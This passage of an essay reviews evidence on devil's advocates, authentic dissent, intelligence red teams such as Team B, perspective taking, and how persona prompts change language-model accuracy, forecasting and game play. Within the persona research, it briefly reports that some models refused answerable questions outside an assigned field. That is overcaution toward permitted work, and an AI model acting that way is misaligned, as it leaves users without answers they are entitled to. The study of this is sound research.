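Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate does better when listeners know that the advocate believes the argument. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds. One member was the experimenters' accomplice, who typed from the same script in every group. In one condition, the accomplice simply dissented. In the other three, the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the group either did not know the advocate's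 real opinion, knew that it was the opposite of the script, or knew that it matched the script. Participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality of these solutions.

The real dissenter outperformed all three kinds of advocate, and the advocate's own opinion made no difference on any measure. The most informative case is the sincere advocate, who held the same belief as the dissenter, used the same words and had listeners who knew about the belief. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to object, and that was apparently enough to remove the benefit.

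Listing more good solutions resembles an increase in coverage, but neither experiment tested whether people reached a correct answer.

### Compared with no challenge at all

Management researchers have a much more favourable view of the devil's advocate. Their experiments often test it alongside dialectical inquiry, in which the challenger also proposes a rival plan. Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarised past research as showing that both techniques improve on an expert-based approach, in which nobody is assigned to challenge the advice. In their own experiment, groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert-based approach.

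Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared groups of fast-rising middle managers that used either dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy with groups that sought consensus. Groups using either conflict technique made better decisions, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using conflict techniques made better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone. This suggests that the discussion itself contributed to the improvement, not just the members' ability.

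An advocate can also help a group find an answer that no member could find alone. In a "hidden profile" problem, each member holds a different clue, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on such a problem than groups that discussed it freely. They warn that the benefit may shrink when the clues are harder to piece together.

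Despite these gains, Schweiger and colleagues' conflict groups were less willing to accept the decision they had reached, and Waddell and colleagues' advocate groups had more personal friction. Either problem could make a good decision harder to carry out.

Devil's advocacy also seems to suit some groups better than others. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate stated better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer. However, advocate groups made up of people who scored low on cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see a problem from several angles, made worse recommendations than the other groups, and their members took part less equally. Every group used one of the two techniques, so the experiment cannot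 show whether having an advocate is better than having none.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these techniques over fifty years. The experiments, mostly on students, favoured the devil's advocate, while case and field studies with practising managers supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad suspects that leadership matters, since real organisations have leaders and most of the experimental groups did not. The experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how well a devil's advocate would work in an agency where a senior official already favours one answer.

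### Both comparisons in one experiment

Most of this evidence is compatible with Nemeth's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no organised challenge and still be a poor substitute for a real dissenter. The management experiments mainly compared advocates with no organised challenge, while Nemeth compared them with real dissenters.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compares real dissent with appointed devil's advocates in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Participants first said which option they preferred and were then put in groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The advocate helped prevent a one-sided search for information, but real disagreement helped more. *Confirmation bias in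 group information seeking and its implications for decision making* (Frey and Schulz-Hardt, 2001), which summarises their research on groups, reports that an appointed advocate reduces the bias, but by less than genuine dissent does.

Kerschreiter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared groups' choices of articles with their members' individual requests. Groups in agreement were more biased than the individual requests would predict, and divided groups were less biased. The balance in a divided group's reading therefore cannot come only from members requesting articles that support their own side. Confidence seems to be part of the reason, since in the 2002 experiment it helped to explain how dissent affected the search. This fits the finding that only groups with some doubt prepared for objections by choosing opposing articles.

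None of Nemeth's three advocates significantly increased the number of solutions people listed, whereas Valacich and Schwenk's advocate groups considered more solutions than their comparison groups. The experiments used different tasks. Nemeth and colleagues also counted the solutions individuals wrote down after the discussion, while Valacich and Schwenk counted those that groups developed together. An advocate may be better at adding options to a discussion than at getting people to think of their own.

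Appointing a devil's advocate may also work best where people already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports an experiment in which groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two options. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put more into it, fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role made it easier for the real dissenter to keep objecting, though the experiment did not establish this. Less escalation is not always an improvement, since an option that has lost money may still be the better choice for the next round.

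Hidden-profile problems provide a better test of accuracy because they have a best answer. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Klocke's *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (2007) reports that the groups whose members disagreed beforehand made better decisions, even when none of them had initially preferred the right candidate. Their disagreement led them to bring up and repeat more information, and to discuss it more evenly.

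In Klocke's experiment, members of divided groups were more inclined to mention information that favoured their initial choice, but they judged the information they heard more fairly. Dissent improved decisions in groups without special training. Training groups to recognise their biases made them discuss more information but did not improve their decisions.

### Why staged dissent is weaker

An appointed devil's advocate may have less effect than a real dissenter because listeners discount an objection they know someone asked for, or because the advocate argues less well than a person who believes the case. In Nemeth's scripts, the believer and the advocate used the same words, so the difference in their effect must have come from how people received them.

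Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with a role-player because they cannot change the mind of someone who is acting. Surprise may also matter. Klocke cites research in which unexpected opinions made people think harder to explain them. An appointed advocate's objection needs no explanation, because objecting is the advocate's job. This would explain why the sincere advocate failed. Listeners had no reason to doubt that the advocate believed the objection, but they still knew why it had come up.

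Outside the laboratory, devil's advocates have to come up with their own arguments, which may be worse than a believer's. Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2023), in *Combining the Devil's Advocate Approach and Verifiability Approach to Assess Veracity*, studied this difference as a way of detecting people who lie about their opinions. Interviewees gave more plausible, immediate, direct and clear answers when they argued for their own view than when they played devil's advocate. The study did not measure the effect on group decisions, but weaker answers would presumably persuade fewer people. In the 2002 experiment, participants made their own arguments, so both causes could have contributed to the advocate's disadvantage, and the result does not show how much each mattered.

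The two causes need different remedies. Preparation can improve an advocate's arguments, but it will not help much if colleagues dismiss them as part of the role. People could dismiss objections from an AI system told to object for the same reason, however well it argues.

In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital that she considers about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a real dissenter. After the firm decides to buy a stock, someone must write a memo arguing that the decision is wrong and then defend it under questioning. The memo takes several days to write, which leaves time to build a strong case, and the work may change the writer's own mind even if colleagues discount the result. The evidence is one firm's experience, not a controlled trial.

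## Red teams and the attempt to think as someone else

Finchwood's memo writer challenges a decision alone, but a red team does so as a group. The group can either review the organisation's own analysis for weak points or play the opponent to work out what the opponent would do. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) reserves "red team" for the reviewers and calls the group that plays the opponent a "red cell", noting that people often confuse the two. American usage is looser. Longbine (2008) writes in *Red Teaming* that the term can mean role-playing the adversary, looking for vulnerabilities or using analytical techniques to improve intelligence estimates.

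In the border crisis, reviewers would start from the analyst's report. They might list every assumption in it, including those hidden behind words such as "typically", and ask what evidence supports each one and what would follow if it were wrong. They should then find the report's assumption that the neighbour's army cannot supply an invasion before spring. A red cell would put the report aside and plan the next month as if it were the neighbour's general staff.

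### How a red cell works

The Ministry of Defence's advice on red cells amounts to these steps.

1. Form a small team and keep it apart from its own side's planners, so that it does not know their intentions.
2. Choose people who know the adversary's politics, economy, culture, armed forces, laws and physical surroundings.
3. Identify the adversary's attitude to the question at hand.
4. Explain that attitude through the conditions the adversary faces and its beliefs, motives and values.
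5. Sort these factors into those that strengthen the attitude and those that hold it back, on a one-page chart called a force field analysis.
6. Use the result to predict what the adversary will do, draft its plans or play its part in a wargame.

The handbook's worked example is about whether an adversary will sign a peace agreement. The adversary's economy is in crisis, and it expects foreign investment if the fighting stops. But it also holds large parts of its enemy's territory and believes the other side started the war. Planners who assume their own side didn't start the war could easily leave that belief off the chart.

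This kind of omission is an example of mirror imaging, the mistake of assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. The Ministry of Defence illustrates it with Pearl Harbor. American officials knew that Japan's leaders thought an attack on the United States was risky and doubted they could win a long war. The officials concluded that Japan would not attack. But the Japanese military expected the United States to accept the loss of its fleet and negotiate rather than fight a long war. The mistake is easy to see in hindsight, but a red cell in 1941 might have made it too.

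### Team B and the Soviet Union

In 1976, a group of outside experts accused American intelligence of mirror imaging on a much larger scale. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that the agencies' joint estimates understated the progress of Soviet weapons, and proposed that outsiders examine the same data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put off the idea in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), there were three "B Teams", two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. The name "Team B" now usually refers to the one on objectives.

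In its report, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B called mirror imaging "perhaps the single gravest cause" of U.S. intelligence agencies' misunderstanding of Soviet aims. Americans generally thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the agencies assumed that Soviet leaders did too and wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

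The Senate committee found serious faults in the exercise, though it did not try to judge who was right. Team B's instructions were to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were "more ambitious and therefore implicitly more threatening" than the agencies thought. Nobody asked it to look for the opposite case. Its members also came from one part of the range of expert opinion, which the committee said had predetermined the outcome. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise a cover for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

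The technical teams did better. They had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts, and the committee judged their contribution constructive. Perhaps the evidence could settle disputes about hardware more fully than disputes about what Soviet leaders wanted.

Better evidence about those leaders came after the Cold War, when researchers on a Pentagon-sponsored study interviewed former Soviet officials. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), the Soviet high command believed it had to avoid using nuclear weapons at "all costs". A Defence Ministry study in 1968 had shown that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. On this central question, the agencies' view, supposedly a mirror image of American thinking, was apparently closer to the truth than Team B's.

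Team B was partly right. It had warned that the Soviet Union would be ready to strike first if war seemed imminent, and according to a History News Network account of the same interviews, American officials had underestimated that danger. The former Soviet officials who were interviewed may also have wanted to make their government look less aggressive than it was. But the case shows why a charge of mirror imaging needs evidence about the opponent. Even if the agencies had assumed without good reason that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, the assumption could still have been correct.

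### The Pentagon's review before the Iraq war

A similar dispute arose over Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, the Pentagon's policy office, headed by Douglas Feith, produced its own analysis of whether Saddam Hussein's government was working with al-Qaeda. The office's Policy Counter Terrorism Evaluation Group re-examined intelligence that the agencies had already assessed.

In 2007, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the office's activities were legal and authorised but that some may have been inappropriate, according to the Pentagon news story *IG Report* (2007). Gary Thomas of Voice of America reported the inspector general's view that the office was predisposed to look for proof of a link. The Center for Public Integrity quotes a further criticism that the office's assessments did not make clear where they departed from the agencies' consensus. Readers could therefore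 have mistaken the office's dissenting views for that consensus. The Pentagon official Eric Edelman replied that the work broke no laws or directives and that the defence secretary and his deputy had ordered it, The Washington Times (2007) reported.

These criticisms concern the policy office as a whole, and the Center for Public Integrity attributes the assessments to another unit of that office, the Office of Special Plans. *Red Team or Red Herring?* (Moran, 2021) examines the evaluation group itself and compares it with Team B. Moran concludes that the group did not help the agencies avoid an intelligence failure, and that the case casts further doubt on using red teams in policy settings. But Moran also thinks outside accounts of the group became a "red herring" that obscured what it had done and distorted the reforms that followed.

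The agencies' consensus on the link with al-Qaeda was closer to the truth than the policy office's alternative. Challenging a consensus can therefore make an assessment worse, especially if the challengers start out hoping for a particular conclusion.

### What case histories leave open

Neither case had a comparison group, so nobody can measure how much Team B changed the 1976 estimate. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the exercise had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees", but it could not say what a more balanced team would have achieved. To measure the effect of red teams, researchers would have to assign them to some estimates at random and later compare the accuracy of the estimates with and without them.

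Favourable case histories have the same problem. Longbine credits the methods behind red teaming with two successes, Field Marshal Slim's 1945 campaign in Burma and T. E. Lawrence's part in the Arab Revolt, and presents the 2003 Iraq war as a misuse of them. But Longbine deliberately chose great commanders who had won. Other commanders may have studied the enemy just as carefully and lost.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of a working red team. Artner and colleagues suggested testing structured techniques in controlled experiments under conditions like those in intelligence agencies, which would be a good start.

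### Why practitioners value red teams

Supporters mainly argue that outsiders don't share an organisation's habits of thought. Longbine's example is the Oakland Athletics, a baseball team with one of the lowest payrolls in the league. Its general manager, Billy Beane, began taking advice from people outside the game, including an economist who had never played, and in 2002 the team tied for the most wins in baseball. However, these outsiders brought statistics that the scouts had not used, as well as a fresh viewpoint.

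Practitioners also describe the conditions a red team needs. The Ministry of Defence wants a sponsor who will act on the findings, a credible leader, and ideally six members, including both subject experts and capable people new to the subject. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017), written for Australia's defence department, puts more weight on planning. It advises organisers to be clear about what they are testing, set suitable objectives, choose the method carefully and work within their resources.

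Senior leaders can be the main obstacle to red teaming. Zenko, in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, reports that they praise dissent in the abstract but rarely encourage it. They are also more willing to study an enemy than to examine their own assumptions, so an organisation may welcome a red cell and still resist a review of its own plans. *Red Team*, Begley's review of Zenko's book, lists some of the worst practices Zenko identified, including appointing a devil's advocate ad hoc, letting a red team set its own scope and adopting its findings as policy.

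This advice comes from experience rather than trials, and following much of it does not guarantee a good result. Team B, for example, had powerful sponsors, eminent members and independence from the agencies, but it lacked the range of opinion that the Senate committee recommended for future panels.

### Tests of thinking as someone else

Researchers have done more to test the skill that red cells depend on. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked students to put themselves in the position of each party to nine conflicts and forecast its decisions. Naval postgraduates, whom the researchers treated as experts, were right 31 percent of the time, and second-year students 33 percent. Guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. But when students in groups each took a role and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones 60 percent of the time.

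Earlier tests had a similar result. An article in Knowledge at Wharton gives accuracy rates of 27 percent for people forecasting without help, 28 percent for 21 game theorists and 61 percent for 352 students who acted out the roles.

The role-players received only short descriptions of their roles and the situation, so they had no inside knowledge of the real parties. Their advantage probably came from responding to one another, because someone forecasting alone has to guess how each side will react to an offer or a threat, while a role-player can see another player react. If so, a red cell may be more useful in a wargame than when it writes an estimate alone. The choice of players may matter too, since Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends people somewhat similar to those they represent.

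Imagining another person's view does not seem to help even with simpler predictions. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments in which people judged others' emotions, tried to spot fake smiles and lies, or predicted the preferences of strangers and partners. They told some participants to put themselves in the other person's shoes and gave others the same task without that instruction. The researchers had expected the instruction to help, as did about 68 percent of the 336 people they surveyed beforehand.

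They measured the effect as a standardised difference:

d = (average accuracy with the instruction − average accuracy without it) ÷ standard deviation

Across all 25 experiments, people told to take the other's perspective scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) lower than the comparison group (d = −0.23, confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person told to take the other's perspective did about as well as someone at the 41st percentile of the comparison group. The loss was small and varied between experiments, but there was no sign of a general benefit.

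The instruction did make people less egocentric, meaning less likely to assume that others saw things as they did. In one task, participants knew that a girl's violin had been moved while she was outside and had to say where she would look for it. Those told to take her perspective were less influenced by knowing it had been moved. But becoming less egocentric improves accuracy only when the other person actually thinks differently. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming they matched their own. The Soviet interviews suggest that the same applies to mirror imaging.

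Trying to think like an opponent can also introduce a bias. In another study they cite, people in competitive negotiations who took the other side's perspective overestimated how selfish that side would be.

### Asking instead of imagining

The last of the 25 experiments compared imagining a partner's views with asking about them. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the questions. A comparison group used whatever method it liked.

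| Method | Average error, in scale points | Answers exactly right, out of 20 | Answers participants thought were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice of method | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the questions (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all the questions | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Imagining made the average error significantly larger than in the comparison group, while asking made it smaller. People who asked about only half of the questions improved only on that half. Participants also had little idea how well their method worked. Confidence ratings hardly differed between groups, and every group greatly overestimated its score.

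The advantage of asking is unsurprising, since these participants heard their partners' opinions before predicting them. An intelligence agency can seldom question an enemy general, who would have good reason to lie anyway. It has to use less direct sources, such as intercepted messages, defectors and people who have worked in the other government. Each of these can mislead, but analysts can also learn something new from them. Likewise, giving a language model the recent speeches and orders of the neighbour's interior minister adds information that the minister's persona alone cannot supply.

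The experiments do not rule out a benefit for coverage, because everyone in them, including the comparison groups, already had to think about another person's mind. Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective taking could remind people to use knowledge they would otherwise overlook, as when a politician considers what citizens want before proposing a policy. In the border crisis, a red cell might be the first to suggest that the neighbour is worried about unrest in its own province. The analysts would still need evidence from the province to judge how likely that is.

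## How a persona changes the accuracy of a model's answers

People who tried to imagine their partner's opinions predicted them less accurately than people who used whatever method they liked. A perspective prompt asks a language model to do something similar. Researchers have mostly tested these prompts with a single expert persona and questions that have known answers. An expert persona usually makes little difference to accuracy, while an ignorant persona often lowers it. Expert personas do affect other features of an answer, such as its depth, its tone and how closely it follows the user's instructions.

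### Exam questions

In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues gave six language models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another, asking each question 25 times. The personas were experts in the question's subject, experts in a different subject, or people with little knowledge. According to Knowledge at Wharton, expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, even when a "physics expert" answered physics questions. The few gains were small and appeared only in particular models. Telling the model to answer as a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six. Assigning an expert persona from a different subject sometimes reduced accuracy too, and some models refused to answer questions outside their assigned field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

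This lopsided result makes sense if a persona only changes how much a model draws on different things it has already learned. Playing a toddler can lead a model to leave out physics it would otherwise use, but it does not gain any physics when it plays a physicist.

An ignorant persona can still be useful when the question is about what someone doesn't know. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models judged how difficult test questions were. Student personas had mixed and mostly small effects, but when GPT-4.1 played a weak student, its F1 score for identifying hard questions rose from 0.189 to 0.575. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses hard questions or wrongly labels others as hard.) Most models also became worse at identifying easy questions, so the persona may simply have led them to call more questions hard.

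Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, set out three criteria for how a persona ought to affect accuracy. An expert persona should do at least as well as no persona. An irrelevant detail, such as a name, should make no difference. And a persona with more relevant expertise or education should do better than one with less. They measured these as follows:

advantage = accuracy with the expert persona − accuracy with no persona

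robustness = the lowest value of (accuracy with an irrelevant persona − accuracy with no persona)

fidelity = (pairs of personas in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of history questions correctly with no persona, 71 percent as a history expert, and between 66 and 70 percent under twelve different names. Its advantage is 1 point because the expert persona scores 1 point above no persona, and its robustness is −4 because the worst-scoring name is 4 points below no persona. If the model scores 68 percent as someone with a primary education, 71 as a high-school graduate and 70 as a college graduate, two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so its fidelity is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

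The researchers applied these measures to nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks, including law, physics, logic puzzles and mathematics. Expert personas matched or beat the baseline prompt in 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The difference was not statistically significant in most tasks.

Giving the model an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, significantly changed its results in 14 to 59 percent of tasks, with drops of almost 30 percentage points at worst. The robustness measure uses the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so it would tend to fall below zero even if these details only added random noise. But in a separate analysis across all models and tasks, names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. Giving a sceptical auditor persona a name and a life story may therefore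 add errors.

Accuracy tended to rise slightly with the persona's stated expertise. Each step up in education added an average of 0.7 percentage points, each step towards a narrower specialism added 0.8, and each step closer to the question's field added 0.2.

The clearest gains came when another language model read each question and wrote a narrow expert persona to fit it, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation. Such a persona also gives the answering model a hint about the question's topic, and the gain may come from that hint. An analyst who doesn't yet know which specialism matters cannot count on the same gain.

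### Losses in recall and gains in tone

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent with no persona to 68.0 percent with the shortest expert persona and 66.3 percent with a long one. The paper also tested expert personas on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks scored out of ten.

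| Type of task | Change in score with an expert persona |
|---|---|
| Extracting information from a text | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Personas also improved writing and role-play. In one example, a persona turned a vague email asking for feedback on a report into one with three specific requests. But in another example, a model with no persona correctly worked out that two dice total at least 3 in 35 of 36 cases, then miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician persona. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests refused on one test from 53.2 to 70.9 percent.

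Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to how developers train models. In pretraining, a model learns facts and basic reasoning from a huge body of text. In later instruction tuning, it learns to follow instructions, adopt a tone and refuse harmful requests. A persona is an instruction, so it strengthens the behaviour learned in the second stage, perhaps at the expense of recalling facts learned in the first. In support of this idea, longer personas improved safety more and impaired recall more. Both effects were also larger in models that developers had trained more heavily to follow such prompts.

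The explanation is plausible, but Hu and colleagues did not test it by examining what happens inside the models. It also doesn't easily explain why scores improved in reasoning and science, which depend on pretraining too. The researchers attribute these gains to better formatting, which would mean that the personas led the language model grading the answers to score them higher, without necessarily making them more correct.

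A persona may also help because it adds text to the prompt, whatever role that text describes. The researchers concluded this from their tests of two models trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Every persona improved those models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and expert personas did barely better than randomly chosen ones. Someone who compared an expert persona only with a blank prompt would wrongly attribute the improvement to expertise.

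### Depth, clarity and instructions

Multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of what people use personas for. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of five without knowing which prompt had produced them. With the best method of choosing an expert persona, the accuracy score fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01. Depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and the average over six qualities barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38.

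Expert personas scored slightly higher when users wanted advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, but lower when users wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates reduce inflation. Their answers were also longer and contained more caveats and jargon, so a judge might score them as deeper even if they contained no better ideas.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) dealt with length directly in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real users' requests that included a role, made a copy of each without the role, and compared the answers to the two versions. Another language model scored the answers against a checklist written for each task. The researchers also added simple rules that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences.

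| Model | Change in expert depth | Change in following exact rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |

The changes are in percentage points of each scale. The average gain in depth across the eight models tested remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. All eight became much worse at following the rules. This could matter to an analyst who needs four probabilities that total 100 percent, because a model playing a blunt general might give a lively assessment but neglect the format.

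Persona answers also tended to include more unsupported specifics, but only because they were longer. A check for such details flagged 7.3 percent of persona answers from the largest Qwen model, most often for a statistic or a named person or institution. The check did not establish whether these details were false. The effect on factual correctness is unclear, because language models from different companies gave conflicting judgments on whether personas raised or lowered it.

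In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, adding a persona came close to filling a blind spot. A user wanted a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a persona, the answer described a generic method. When the prompt added "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, could cause brain swelling in patients with brain injuries. But this is one pair of answers, picked as an illustration, and a second answer without the persona might have included the same warning.

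### What a fixed answer cannot show

The exam results don't show whether a persona would have led the model to suggest that warning more often, because an exam supplies the possible answers. If the border crisis were a multiple-choice question with the four explanations as options, the model would not have to think of internal policing itself. Like most of the ACH trials, the question could only measure how well the model weighs the explanations it is given.

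A persona could therefore lower a model's exam accuracy and still be useful earlier in the analysis. In a hypothetical case, answering as the neighbour's interior minister raises the chance that the model mentions internal policing from 20 to 60 percent, but lowers its accuracy on the multiple-choice version from 72 to 68 percent. The exam would measure only the drop in accuracy. That drop would still matter, because an analyst who kept using the persona to weigh the four explanations would get less accurate judgments. It might be better to use the persona to collect explanations and a plain prompt to judge them, although none of these experiments tested this approach.

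Many questions with a fixed answer but no list of options have a similar limitation. A mathematics problem has one correct result, so the grader gives no credit for an unusual approach that produces a wrong one. The checklists that Ji and colleagues used come closer to measuring coverage, because an answer earns marks for each relevant point it includes. But a language model wrote each checklist from the request without the persona, so an answer would earn nothing for raising a consideration that appeared in neither the request nor the model's checklist.

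### Personas in a strategy game

A persona might also affect what a model does without making it better at answering questions. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) tested this in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, using a game of world conquest similar to Risk. They gave 50 personas to GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small. The personas included a geopolitical strategist, a retired intelligence officer and a child laughing at a street performer.

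Before each game, the researchers turned the persona into priorities, such as attacking the player with the most territory or leaving units where they were. A program, rather than the model, then picked moves at random in proportion to those priorities. The researchers set the priorities in two ways. In the direct method, the model read the persona and the list of priorities and rated each priority from 0 to 100. In the questionnaire method, the model answered in character whether statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions" were true, and each answer added points to some priorities and subtracted points from others.

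With the direct method, GPT-4o's strategic personas played hardly any better than the rest. The correlation between how strategic a persona seemed and its skill rating was 0.08 in one tournament and 0.05 in another. With the questionnaire, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.40. In one questionnaire tournament, the strategist persona finished first and the child persona last, though the persona of someone afraid of throwing things away came fifth. Results varied for the other models, and the link was much weaker for Llama 3.

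The questionnaire seems to have helped by turning a vague character into specific rules, which the program applied throughout the game. Someone planning as the neighbour's general staff might do something similar by first asking the model, in character, how much the general staff fears unrest at home or how many casualties it would accept. But each statement in the questionnaire, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers edited, corresponded to particular priorities in the game, so part of the benefit may have come from those links. Some personas beat others, but they played only against one another, so the tournament does not show whether the strategist would beat a model with no persona.

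### Forecasting

Forecasting is the closest of these tasks to intelligence work, because the forecaster has to judge an outcome that nobody yet knows. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, for which lower is better:

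Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 percent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.09. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, only modestly better than the 0.25 that results from always forecasting 50 percent.

| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
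| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Answer as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

Telling a model to play a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, made almost no difference to its accuracy. A longer version of the persona had similarly little effect in a second experiment, which added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. In the main analysis, only the two prompts that reduced accuracy had statistically significant effects. The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts further from 50 percent, which increases the error when they are wrong.

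Expertise was unlikely to help with some of the questions, such as whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher a week later. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) used questions that experts answer professionally. They had GPT-4o forecast inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area under 2,368 economist personas, and compared the results with 100 forecasts per round made without a persona. The personas did not measurably improve accuracy, including on data from after the model's training.

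The personas' forecasts were also nearly identical. For inflation in the current year, the standard deviation of their forecasts was typically 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 among human forecasters. In a typical round, the middle half of the personas gave the same figure. All of them had received the same economic data and central bank statement, which probably influenced their forecasts far more than a short biography did. Iadisernia and Camassa note that an earlier study by Hansen and colleagues had a partly different result. Hansen and colleagues built personas from the backgrounds of real American forecasters, and accuracy fell when they replaced these personas with a generic forecaster.

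A persona's biography can change a model's answer when it implies a view about the question. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o to forecast American inflation in 2021 using data available at four points that year. One persona was an economist who had worked through the oil shocks of the 1970s, and another had started work in the mid-2000s, when inflation was low. With April's data, the older economist's forecast was 1.70 percentage points higher than the younger one's. By October the gap had shrunk to 0.38 points, as new data pushed both forecasts towards the actual figure.

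The models had already seen that figure, an average of 6.93 percent, in their training data. Stevanović therefore focuses on the gap between the personas:

measured gap = gap due to experience + (older persona's leakage − younger persona's leakage)

Leakage is the amount by which knowing the outcome shifts a forecast. If it shifts both forecasts equally, the gap between them doesn't change. But the older persona's prompt mentioned the oil embargo and high inflation of the 1970s, which also appear in many later articles about 2021, so it could have drawn out more of the model's knowledge of the outcome. Stevanović replies that this would not easily explain the shrinking gap, and that forecasts with no persona always fell between the other two.

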